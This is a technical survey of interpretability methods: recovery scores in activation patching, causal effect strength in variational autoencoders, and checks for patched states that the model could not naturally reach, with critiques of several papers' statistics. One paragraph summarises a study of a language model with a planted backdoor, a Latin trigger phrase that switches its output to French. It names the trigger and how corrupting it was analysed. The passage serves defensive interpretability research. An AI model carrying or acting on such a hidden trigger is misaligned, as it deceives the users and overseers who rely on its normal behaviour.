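Researchers usually report the recovery score from the first IOI example, whatever replaces the activation. This score is the shift that the patch produces divided by the gap between the clean and counterfactual runs. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the counterfactual run and 1 after denoising one component. Recovery is then (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.50. If the two answers are the only options, the right one has probabilities of 0.982, 0.119 and 0.731 in those three runs. Measured in probabilities, recovery for the same patch is (0.731 − 0.119)/(0.982 − 0.119), or about 0.71. The scores differ because the same change in logit difference moves the probability much more near an even choice than near certainty.

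A third common score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output distribution with the clean one:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The sum runs over all possible tokens $t$, and the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. The table shows all three scores for four possible patches, using the same clean and counterfactual runs as above.

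| Logit difference after the patch | Recovery by logit difference | By probability | By KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (partial recovery) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| −5 (the patch makes things worse) | −0.50 | −0.13 | −1.41 |
| 7 (the patch overshoots) | 1.50 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 0 (the model can no longer choose) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The harm done by the patch in the second row barely shows when the score is probability. The counterfactual run already gives the right answer a probability of only 0.119, and a probability cannot fall below zero, so no patch can score lower than −0.14. Logit differences have no such floor. They also suit the transformer's structure, because each component adds a vector to the residual stream and so, apart from the final normalisation, adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage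 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The last row shows a weakness of the logit difference. A patch that only damages the model, leaving both answers equally likely, still scores 0.33 because the counterfactual run favoured the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the score of each answer separately. Unlike the logit difference, KL divergence penalises any departure from the clean run. This catches overshooting, but it also counts changes that have nothing to do with the task.

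### When the denominator is small

The recovery ratio becomes unstable when the clean and counterfactual runs give nearly the same output. If the two outputs differ by 6 logits, a patch that shifts the output by 0.3 logits gives a recovery ratio of 0.05, but the same shift gives a ratio of 3 if they differ by only 0.1.

Published work handles small denominators in several ways. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops the pairs that have them, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. Dropping pairs changes the population the result describes, so a paper should report how many it dropped. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) keeps every case but sets the most extreme 5% at each end to the cut-off value. Li and Janson, in causal tracing, average the numerators and denominators before dividing. Suppose one pair has a shift of 3 and a gap of 6, and another has a shift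 of 0.3 and a gap of 0.1. The mean of the two ratios is 1.75, but dividing the average shift by the average gap gives 1.65/3.05, or about 0.54.

The denominator can also change sign depending on the comparison input. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a classifier of particle-collision data. Replacing the input with other realistic data made the denominator negative, while Gaussian noise made it positive at every strength tried, so the two sets of recovery scores can't be plotted on the same axis.

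### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

By 2023, researchers were choosing between noise and matched prompts, and between probabilities and logit differences, more or less by habit. Zhang and Nanda compared the alternatives. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they built 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Across the different group sizes they tried, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with a matched subject. Some of the peak came from restoring layers jointly. With noise, the peaks for groups of three, five and ten layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums of their single-layer effects.

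The score also affected the conclusion. Meng and colleagues had placed factual recall at the subject's last token. With matched prompts, MLP effects at that token were 4.33 times those at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the logit difference ratio fell to 0.77, so the middle tokens had more effect than the last.

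For IOI, each head of GPT-2 small was patched on 500 prompts and counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Each entry below gives the number of known heads of that kind that the method detected.

| Comparison and score | Name movers | Duplicate-token heads | Heads that steer attention away from the repeated name | Negative name movers | Induction heads |
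|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt, probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, probability | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Matched prompt, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The first row is missing negative head 11.10 because probability can't go below zero. The right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the counterfactual run, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. A head needed an effect below −0.027 to be detected, and the effect of 11.10 was −0.022. When the counterfactual used three unrelated names, the probability was only 0.0005 and this measure missed both negative heads, although the logit difference could still detect them.

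Zhang and Nanda recommended using matched prompts where they are available, partly because noise can put the model in states that don't occur in normal use. They also recommended logit difference as the score. Practice still varies. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) follows the advice to use logits, while *Causality ≠ Invariance* measures probability.

### Tests in newer models

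Two studies from 2026 repeated parts of this comparison. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model with a planted backdoor, a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. They corrupted the phrase with either noise or common English words such as "the", using 30 prompts and five random draws for each. Noise made the model produce garbled text in 6 of the 10 cases they inspected. When they restored the final position at layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. They attribute the gap at layer 3 to noise leaving nothing usable at the phrase's positions, which heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to read.

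Kulumba and colleagues found a narrower median gap between the clean and corrupted runs with noise than with ordinary words, although they had worried that garbled output would widen it. The median corrupted logit difference was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with ordinary words, so noise did less to restore the model's preference for English.

In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) had three models that take both images and text judge whether a request was safe given a picture. The matched pictures differed only in one small region, such as the colour of a traffic light. Adding noise to the image changed the verdict in only 62 of 198 runs. In those runs, the verdict reached the final token within two layers of the point found with matched pictures. Using logit difference instead of probability as the output score moved that point by at most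 one layer.

These results suggest that the choice of comparison input and output score matters less for large effects than for small ones. Both studies restored the entire residual stream at one position, where recovery climbs from near 0 to near 1 over a few layers, and almost any score will show such a jump. The disagreements in Zhang and Nanda's tests involved single heads and groups of MLP layers, many of which had effects close to the threshold. The checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes repeating the experiment with other corruptions, scores and seeds, regardless of effect size.

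### Outputs that are not one token

Some longer or non-verbal outputs can still be reduced to a number for use in the recovery formula. Kulumba and colleagues averaged the logits of a set of French words and subtracted the average for a set of English ones. *Trust, but Don't Verify* scores numerical estimates by their expected first digit, which is the sum of each digit multiplied by its probability. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that predicts values in tables, and uses the predicted value directly in the formula.

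For a longer text, a researcher can supply a fixed reference answer $y$ and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Scoring one fixed wording needs no sampling, but a patch could make the model express the same content differently. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that scores on individual tokens are often too narrow for behaviours such as following instructions. A similar problem arises in masked diffusion language models, which fill in a block of blank tokens over several passes. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores the first blank after a single pass, so the result describes the model's initial estimate and may not hold for the finished text.

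The alternative is to generate the text and classify it. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues let their models answer 120 requests freely while adding a vector that pushed the internal state towards "unsafe". A separate language model judged whether each answer contained a warning. In one model, the vector raised the share of answers with warnings from 44% to 63%, while a random vector of the same size raised it to 48%. One author labelled 100 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with it on 82. More than half of the disagreements came from general safety tips, which the author counted as warnings and the judge did not. An effect of a few percentage points would therefore depend on whether such tips count as warnings.

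For a VAE, the usual score is reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the pixels of two images. The recovery formula works unchanged even though lower is better. If the error against the original image is 0.02 in the clean run, 0.10 in the counterfactual run and 0.06 after the patch, recovery is 0.5. However, pixel error doesn't measure meaning, so moving an object slightly to the left can raise the error more than removing a small but important detail.

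Image-text similarity comes closer to measuring what an image depicts. A separate network, such as OpenAI's CLIP, converts an image and a caption into two vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Taking the image's similarity to "a photo of a dog" and subtracting its similarity to a counterfactual caption, such as "a photo of a cat", gives a rough equivalent of the logit difference. The score is limited by the quality of the network that computes it, and a patch may change the score through details that CLIP responds to but people would not notice.

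### Pairing runs by sampling seed

Generated text and images bring in a further source of variation. Two unpatched runs with different sampling seeds already produce different outputs, so a difference between a patched run with one seed and an unpatched run with another mixes the effect of the patch with the effect of the seed. Using the same seed for both removes most of the second part. If $Y_p$ and $Y_u$ are the patched and unpatched scores, then

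$$\text{Var}(Y_p - Y_u) = \text{Var}(Y_p) + \text{Var}(Y_u) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_p, Y_u)$$

The covariance between the two scores is zero with separate seeds and usually positive with a shared seed, because the same starting noise tends to give similar images. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 10 across seeds and the paired scores have a correlation of 0.9. The difference then has a standard deviation of 4.5 with shared seeds and 14.1 with separate ones. Separate seeds would still give the right average effect with enough runs, but they would need ten times as many seeds for the same precision. A claim about a single output, such as "without this component, this image would have had no dog in it", requires a shared seed however many runs there are.

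Starting two runs from the same seed does not always keep their randomness matched. Some diffusion samplers draw fresh noise at every step, and each draw has to match. In text generation, once the patch changes a token, the same random number selects from a different probability distribution in each run, and the pairing weakens as the text gets longer. With Gaussian corruption, the corrupted run and the patched run should also share the same noise.

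One shared seed gives the patch's effect for only one set of random draws, and another seed might give a smaller effect or reverse its sign. Researchers should therefore compute the paired difference for several seeds, average the differences within each prompt, and then average over prompts. Otherwise, twenty seeds on one prompt would be counted as twenty independent prompts.

An experiment that compares rates instead of matched pairs needs an unpatched baseline. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 27 prompts produced at least two correct and two false answers. Patching an activation from a correct run into a false one gave a correct answer in 33.3% of 24 trials at the best layer. Resampling the prompt without a patch gave a correct answer in 10.4% of 48 trials, so about a third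 of the patched success rate would be expected without a patch. The reported p-value of 0.025 is not corrected for choosing the best of 28 layers, and the average success rate across all 28 was 16.0%.

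## Causal effect strength in variational autoencoders and its calibration

A VAE's latent code is the list of values for its latent dimensions. A researcher can change these values without a second input, because the decoder will turn any values into an image. Choosing how far to move a dimension is harder. Causal effect strength (CES) is the average change in the output over a set range of moves. Its two versions use different ranges and score the change differently.

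### CES, specificity and modularity

In their 2025 study of image models, Roy and colleagues encode an image, sweep one latent dimension from −3 to 3 while the others stay fixed, and compare the decoded images with the normal reconstruction. The CES of dimension $i$ is

$$\text{CES}_{2025}(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \| D(z) - D(\tilde z_i) \|^2$$

where $D$ is the decoder, $z$ is the code of image $x$, and $\tilde z_i$ is the same code with dimension $i$ changed. The range from −3 to 3 covers 99.7% of the standard bell curve.

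This version sums the squared differences across pixels. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, instead average the absolute difference over all output values. No constant factor converts one measure to the other. On a 4,096-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.1 and changing 41 pixels by 1 both score about 41 on the first measure, but they score 0.1 and 0.01 respectively on the second.

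Intervention specificity measures how concentrated the change is. The 2025 study divides the squared change at each pixel by the total, computes the entropy $H$ of these shares, and defines specificity as $1/(H + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A change spread evenly over 4,096 pixels has an entropy of 8.3 and a specificity of 0.12, while one spread evenly over 100 pixels has a specificity of 0.22.

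Circuit modularity measures whether different properties of the input affect different parts of the network. In the 2025 version, the researcher changes one property of an image at a time, such as its colour or size, and records how much each neuron in a layer shifts. Modularity is 1 minus the average correlation between the shifts for different properties.

The 2026 paper redefines modularity for data in tables. Its experiments perturb one group of input features at a time, such as all the columns about employment, and measure how far each latent dimension moves. If $p_d$ lists the share of dimension $d$'s total response that comes from each of $G$ groups, then

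$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} \frac{H(p_d)}{\log G}$$

for $N$ latent dimensions. Modularity is 1 if every dimension responds to a single group and 0 if every dimension responds equally to all of them. A dimension that owes half its response to one of four groups, with the rest evenly split, contributes 0.10.

The 2026 paper doesn't give its formula for specificity, but it can't be the earlier one. The paper reports values of about 0.04 for 4,096-pixel images, and the earlier formula can't go below 0.12 at that size. Readers therefore can't compare any of the three measures across the two papers.

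### Scaling the sweep to the posterior

The distribution that the encoder returns for an input is called the posterior, with a mean $\mu_d$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_d$ for each latent dimension. Roy and colleagues argue that a fixed sweep exaggerates the effect of dimensions with narrow posteriors, since it tests the decoder at values far from any it would normally receive. They give the example of a dimension with a variance of 0.01, for which they place the end of the sweep 300 standard deviations from the mean. The correct distance is 30, because a variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, and 3/0.1 is 30. (Dividing by the variance instead gives 300.)

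Their calibrated sweep sets the dimension to $\mu_d + s_d t$, with 51 evenly spaced values of $t$ from −3 to 3. The scale $s_d$ is

$$s_d = \max\left(\text{std}(\mu_d),\ \sqrt{\exp\big(\overline{\log \sigma_d^2}\big)}\right)$$

The first term is the spread of the posterior means across the dataset, and the second is the typical width of the posterior for a single input.

A linear decoder shows what the scale does. Let $\bar J$ be the average absolute slope of the outputs with respect to dimension $d$. Moving the dimension by $\delta$ changes the outputs by $\bar J|\delta|$ on average. Over an even sweep from −3 to 3, the average of $|\delta|$ is 1.5, so

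$$\text{CES}_{\text{fixed}} \approx 1.5\,\bar J, \qquad \text{CES}_{\text{calibrated}} \approx 1.5\,\bar J\, s_d$$

With an average slope of 0.2, the fixed sweep gives a CES of 0.30, and the calibrated sweep gives 0.03 if the scale is 0.1. The derivation treats both sweeps as centred on the input's own mean, but the fixed sweep is centred on zero, which raises the average distance from the mean from 1.5 to 1.67 for an input with a mean of 1. Under the squared error of the 2025 paper, the ratio of calibrated to fixed CES would be $s_d^2$, so a scale of 0.1 would reduce CES a hundredfold.

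The calibration is well motivated because it keeps CES from depending on the scale of the latent code. Suppose two networks encode the same information, but the first uses code values ten times smaller and decoder weights ten times larger to compensate. They produce identical images, but the first has a CES ten times higher under the fixed sweep. Under the calibrated sweep, both have the same CES.

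### How large the correction can be

VAE training already limits this kind of shrinkage. It penalizes the KL divergence between each posterior over the latent code and the prior, which is a standard normal distribution. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, splits the average penalty into the information that the code carries about the input and the mismatch between the prior and the aggregate posterior, which is the mixture of the posteriors for all inputs. Training therefore encourages the aggregate posterior to have a variance of about 1.

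The variance of that mixture is the variance of the posterior means plus the average posterior variance. If the two add up to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, and the scale is at least $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. (Slightly lower values are possible, because the formula for $s_d$ averages the logarithm of the posterior variance.)

| Posterior variance | Variance of the means | Scale $s_d$ | Fixed CES divided by calibrated CES |
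|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The first row is the case that motivated the calibration, where the correction is 1%. Each posterior is narrow, but the posteriors for different inputs are spread across the whole range, so the decoder was trained on values far from any one of them.

Real models follow this rule approximately. Asperti and Trentin (2020), in *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders*, call it the variance law and use it to check that the penalty is working. On a dataset of small photographs, their models had a total variance between 0.92 and 1.01 from the 50th training epoch onwards. On celebrity faces, it ranged from 0.62 to 1.02. Even a total of 0.62 implies a scale of at least 0.56, so the correction is less than a factor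 of two. These totals are for whole models, so a single dimension could deviate further from the rule.

A tenfold correction would require both variances to be 0.01 or less, for a total of at most 0.02. Training strongly discourages such small variances. With both at 0.01 and the means centred on zero, the penalty for the dimension is 1.81 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Enlarging the code about sevenfold and shrinking the decoder weights to match would raise both variances to 0.5 and reduce the penalty to 0.35 nats without changing the images.

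A stronger KL penalty pushes the posterior width towards 1, as Demisse shows from its gradient, whereas Roy and colleagues describe a scale of about 0.1 as common under strong KL regularisation. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) describes the end state, in which some dimensions become passive, with means near 0 and variances near 1, and the decoder ignores them. Passive dimensions therefore have a scale of about 1 and a low CES under either sweep.

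The 2026 paper reports neither the scales nor a fixed-sweep CES for the same models, so the size of the correction is unknown. A rough comparison suggests it was small on dSprites, a set of simple black-and-white shapes that both studies used. In the 2025 study, multiplying the KL penalty by four reduced the squared-error CES to 0.61 of its usual value. If every effect shrank equally, absolute error would fall to the square root of 0.61, which is 0.78. The calibrated figure in the 2026 study is 0.79, though with different networks. Calibration should matter more for autoencoders that have no prior or other constraint to fix the size of the code.

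### Ninety models trained on images

Each of the 90 models in the 2025 study (six architectures, five datasets, three seeds) had ten latent dimensions and was trained for 30 epochs. DCI, the main measure of disentanglement, is high when each latent dimension carries information about only one property of the image.

| Architecture | What differs from a standard VAE | CES, dSprites | DCI, dSprites | CES, 3DShapes | DCI, 3DShapes |
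|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | Nothing | 8.23 | 0.100 | 22.85 | 0.669 |
| β-VAE | Multiplies the KL penalty by β = 4 | 5.02 | 0.305 | 18.84 | 0.805 |
| FactorVAE | A second network penalises dependence between dimensions | 7.69 | 0.104 | 21.34 | 0.749 |
| β-TC-VAE | Splits the KL penalty into three weighted parts | 8.23 | 0.090 | 22.88 | 0.681 |
| DIP-VAE-II | Penalises covariance between dimensions | 7.88 | 0.171 | 19.51 | 0.867 |
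| VQ-VAE | Replaces the code with entries from a learned list | 0.17 | 0.075 | 9.42 | 0.424 |

3DShapes contains coloured images of objects in a room. The β-TC-VAE row nearly repeats the first row because the study gave all three parts of the penalty a weight of 1, which makes their sum equal to the ordinary penalty. The study therefore effectively compared five architectures. The 2026 study gave one of the parts a weight of 6, so its β-TC-VAE is a different model.

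Roy and colleagues report a trade-off between CES and disentanglement. They attribute it to a stronger KL penalty, which suppresses some dimensions and leaves each of the others to specialise in one property. Across the continuous architectures, CES and DCI correlated at −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes. The correlation was not significant on celebrity faces or on SmallNORB, a set of toy photographs. On the fifth dataset, MPI3D, dead latent dimensions made DCI infinite for several models. The results therefore do not fully support the paper's conclusion that the trade-off holds on all five datasets.

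The two strong correlations also depend on very few points. The dSprites correlation uses five points and weakens to −0.42 without β-VAE. The reported 3DShapes correlation matches the published averages only if DIP-VAE-II is excluded, which leaves four points. Including it gives −0.92.

Varying β alone gives better evidence. On dSprites, with one seed, CES fell steadily from 8.1 to 3.1 as β rose from 1 to 16. DCI rose from 0.09 to 0.57 overall, but dipped from 0.47 at β = 4 to 0.38 at β = 8. The paper attributes the dip to a tension between suppressing dimensions and keeping them. Seed variation could explain it just as well, since the three seeds at β = 4 ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 and the sweep used the highest.

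The same spread weakens a claim of statistical significance. The paper gives a 95% interval of 0.176 to 0.434 for β-VAE's DCI on dSprites, which doesn't overlap with the standard VAE's, but that interval is the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. A conventional 95% interval from the three seeds runs from about −0.09 to 0.70. All three β-VAE seeds scored above the standard VAE's average of 0.100, so the direction of the difference is plausible, but three seeds are too few to estimate its size well. CES varied less, with a mean of 21.3 and a standard deviation of 0.55 for FactorVAE on 3DShapes.

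*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) summarises tests of more than 12,000 models with 50 seeds, in which the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variance in scores. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that hyperparameters and seeds matter more than the choice of model.

Roy and colleagues also conclude that β-VAE runs out of capacity when the data have nearly as many properties as the code has dimensions. β-VAE improved DCI on dSprites (five properties) and 3DShapes (six) and lowered it on celebrity faces (ten). But the number of properties can't be the whole explanation, because β-VAE also lowered DCI on SmallNORB, which has only five properties, from 0.268 to 0.223.

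### Why CES fails on discrete codes

VQ-VAE had the lowest reconstruction loss of the six architectures, yet its CES on dSprites was 0.17, compared with 5 or more for the others. A VQ-VAE replaces the encoder's output vector with the nearest of 512 learned entries. If a sweep changes one number in that vector but the nearest entry stays the same, the decoder receives the same input and the image doesn't change. The low score reflects an unsuitable intervention, and the code may still matter a great deal. The authors suggest swapping one entry for another instead.

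Specificity fails in the opposite direction. Because almost no pixels change, the entropy is close to zero and specificity exceeds 200,000, compared with about 0.19 for the continuous models.

The paper describes VQ-VAE's CES as near zero on every dataset, but it was 9.42 on 3DShapes and 1.82 on SmallNORB, the latter not far below β-VAE's 2.37. A sweep can evidently push the vector past the boundary between codebook entries. How often that happens depends on how the entries are spaced, so even these higher values are hard to compare with those of continuous models.

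In a continuous model, a CES near zero shows that the decoder makes little use of a dimension, but a separate test is needed to establish whether the encoder stores anything there. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, trained 180 autoencoders and found that collapsed dimensions, whose means barely vary, could still carry information about the image's label. They had to correct for the tiny scale of the variation to detect this information.

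### Seventy-five models, mostly trained on tables

The 2026 study dropped VQ-VAE and trained the other five architectures on four tabular datasets and dSprites, again with three seeds each. All networks were fully connected and had ten latent dimensions. Average CES was 0.113 on tabular data and 0.150 on images. β-VAE had the largest gap, averaging 0.043 on tabular data and 0.133 on images.

| Dataset | Input values | β-VAE CES | Standard VAE CES | β-VAE error | Standard VAE error |
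|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | About 100 | 0.0003 | 0.078 | 0.951 | 0.477 |
| Bank Marketing | About 50 | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.791 | 0.297 |
| Wine Quality | 11 | 0.056 | 0.173 | 0.867 | 0.361 |
| Credit Default | 23 | 0.087 | 0.160 | 0.523 | 0.246 |
| dSprites | 4,096 | 0.133 | 0.168 | 0.260 | 0.246 |

The error is the mean squared reconstruction error. On Wine Quality, where every feature has a variance of 1, a model that always output the average would have an error of about 1. β-VAE's error of 0.867 shows that it learned very little.

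Roy and colleagues attribute the collapse to the columns of a table, which differ in type and carry more separate information than neighbouring pixels, which are largely redundant. The same limit on capacity therefore does more damage to tables than to images. They acknowledge that they tried only one value of β, and propose testing values from 1.5 to 8 to see whether the decline is gradual or sudden.

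Theory for simplified models suggests an answer. *A Generalised Linear Model Framework for β-Variational Autoencoders* (2020) shows that a latent dimension stays active only if the data's variance along the matching direction exceeds a cut-off proportional to β. As β rises, the dimension's activity shrinks smoothly, reaching zero at the cut-off. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) also finds an exact threshold, beyond which only the collapsed state is stable. Wine Quality has 11 standardised features, so the variances along all directions add up to 11. If the cut-off equals β, as it does when the output noise has a variance of 1, at most two dimensions can stay active with β = 4 and at most ten with β = 1.

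The relative weight of the KL penalty at a given β also depends on the size of the data. If the training loss sums the errors over all output values, the total error is usually far larger for an image with 4,096 pixels than for a table with 11 columns, so the same KL penalty matters less for the image. *Three-body renormalization group limit cycles based on unsupervised feature learning* (2021), a physics application, uses a normalised β, which is β times the number of latent dimensions divided by the number of input values. For β = 4 and ten dimensions, this is 0.01 on dSprites and 3.6 on Wine Quality. This gap could explain much of the difference between images and tables, but not the order of the tables, because Adult Income has the lowest normalised β of the four tables (about 0.4) and collapsed the most. Until someone compares the datasets at the same normalised β, the results support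 a warning about β = 4 on these tables more than a general claim about tabular data.

CES depends on the units of the output, and an average change of 0.1 means something different for a pixel than for a standardised column. It is therefore not always comparable between images and tables, although the authors argue that it is because its formula doesn't involve feature groups. The units on dSprites are also unclear. The paper describes the pixels as unaltered zeros and ones, but then a plain grey image with every pixel at 0.5 would have an error of 0.25, about the same as the trained models. Either the software rescaled the pixels, or the image models also learned little.

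### CES and reconstruction error

Across all 75 models, CES had a correlation of −0.886 with reconstruction error, so error alone accounts for about 78% of its variance. Part of this correlation is unavoidable because a decoder that ignores its code gives the same output for every input, which makes CES zero and the error large.

Roy and colleagues reply that poor reconstruction is how the bottleneck works, so it doesn't confound the result. A strong penalty limits what the code can carry, which makes reconstruction worse and reduces the effect of moving the code. They add that three architectures with nearly equal error on Credit Default (0.246 to 0.259) still differ in CES (0.157, 0.160 and 0.183). They also report that the overall order of the architectures stays the same after they statistically remove the effect of error, although the differences shrink.

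The reply is reasonable for the claim that β-VAE's dimensions have weak effects on tables, but less persuasive for the claim that CES reveals something about internal structure that reconstruction error doesn't. On Credit Default, the standard VAE and FactorVAE differ by only 0.003, and DIP-VAE-II accounts for the rest of the gap. The authors recommend reporting reconstruction error alongside CES, which would let readers compare models of similar quality.

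### What three seeds can establish

The study compared the ten pairs of architectures on five measures, for 50 tests in all. Eleven differences were significant after correction for multiple testing. Nine of these were in CES, which differed significantly for every pair except the standard VAE and FactorVAE. Specificity differed significantly for one pair and modularity for none.

The authors used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to have the same sign and gives more weight to larger differences. With three seeds there are only $2^3 = 8$ possible patterns of signs, so even when all three differences agree, the two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25, and no single dataset could give a significant result. The authors therefore pooled all five datasets, which gave 15 pairs per test and lowered the minimum p-value to 0.00006, or 0.003 after correction. Seven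 of the CES comparisons reached that minimum, which means that all 15 differences in each had the same sign.

That consistency is good evidence about these five datasets but weaker evidence about new ones, because three seeds on one dataset are not three independent datasets. With one average per dataset, the minimum p-value would be 2/32, or about 0.06. Pooling also assumes that architecture has a similar effect on every dataset, and the authors concede that the β-VAE results contradict this. In replying to the objection about reconstruction error, they attribute nine of the eleven significant results to dSprites alone, but those tests used all five datasets.

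### Modularity and the random-grouping control

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, modularity is about 50% lower on tables than on images, but the averages in the text are 0.092 for tables and 0.125 for images, a difference of 26%. The 50% figure fits only the standard VAE and FactorVAE, which both scored 48% lower on tables. β-VAE scored higher on tables (0.132) than on images (0.087).

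The researchers attribute the gap to the data. Shapes in dSprites vary independently in size and position, while age, education and occupation are related in real populations, so a model is less likely to give each of these traits its own dimension. But the result also depends on how the researchers grouped the features. They grouped tabular features by meaning, and for dSprites they assigned each pixel to the property that affected it most.

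To test the groups, they shuffled the features among them ten times for each model, keeping the group sizes the same, and recomputed modularity. If the groups reflect something the model has learned, the real ones should score higher than the shuffled ones. They did, but only by 0.019 (0.099 versus 0.080), so about four-fifths of the modularity score would appear with arbitrary groups. One likely reason is that perturbing a large group moves most dimensions more than perturbing a small one does, which makes the responses uneven whatever the features mean.

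The part of the score that depends on meaning, 0.019, is smaller than the 0.033 gap between tables and images. The paper reports the shuffled score only as an average over all 75 models. Subtracting it separately for tables and for images would show how much of the gap comes from the number and size of the groups.

### Specificity and downstream accuracy

Roy and colleagues also tested whether these measures predict how useful a model's latent code is for another task. They trained a simple classifier on the code and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Specificity had a correlation of 0.46 with AUC across the 75 models, the highest of any measure. CES had a correlation of −0.23, so a dimension with a strong effect on the output isn't necessarily useful for classification. They recommend using specificity to choose architectures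 for tabular data.

That advice goes further than the evidence. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about 21% of the variance in AUC, and specificity also correlated negatively with robustness (−0.54). A more serious problem is that the 75 models come from five datasets that differ in size and difficulty. In the 2025 study, Roy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between CES and DCI when they pooled the datasets, but a strongly negative one within dSprites and within 3DShapes. The pooled correlation between specificity and AUC could be misleading in the same way. On dSprites, specificity varied by no more than 0.002 between seeds, while its standard deviation across the tabular models was at least ten times that, which suggests that it depends mostly on the dataset. If datasets with high specificity are also easier to classify, the correlation would appear even if specificity didn't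 help in choosing an architecture for any one dataset.

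## Checking whether the patched state is one the model could reach

The calibrated sweep keeps each latent dimension of a VAE within the range that the decoder normally receives. Activation patching has a related problem that a range check can't solve. A patched value comes from a real run, so it is normal on its own, but patching combines it with activations from a different run, and perhaps no real input produces that combination. The model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use, and the researcher will credit the component with a role it doesn't have.

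### Leaving the circle

Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both valid. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, although each coordinate is within its normal range. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and proves that, among convex regions (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes guarantee that every such swap gives a point inside the region.

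The proof guarantees that for any other convex region, some swaps land outside it, but not that most do. For two points drawn uniformly at random from the filled circle, about one swap in ten lands outside.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested three interventions: adding the difference between two groups' average activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few learned features), and patching along learned directions. They compared natural and altered activations by earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than the distance between comparable sets of natural activations. They caution that this difference doesn't make conclusions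 from these methods wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some departures from the natural range have no effect on the output. Suppose the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$. If $v$ is in the null space of $W$, meaning $Wv = 0$, then adding it to $h$ doesn't change the result, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless for most claims about the computation as a whole. They call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

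They illustrate this with a small network that adds up three units and chooses class A if the sum is positive. The patch subtracts the average class B activation from the average class A activation and adds the result to the activations of each class B example.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
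| Class B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first example, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second example, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds on both examples, but a 100% success rate would not show that it works through different units. On the first example, it works only through unit 3, which no natural example activates. On the second, it works through unit 1, which class A also uses.

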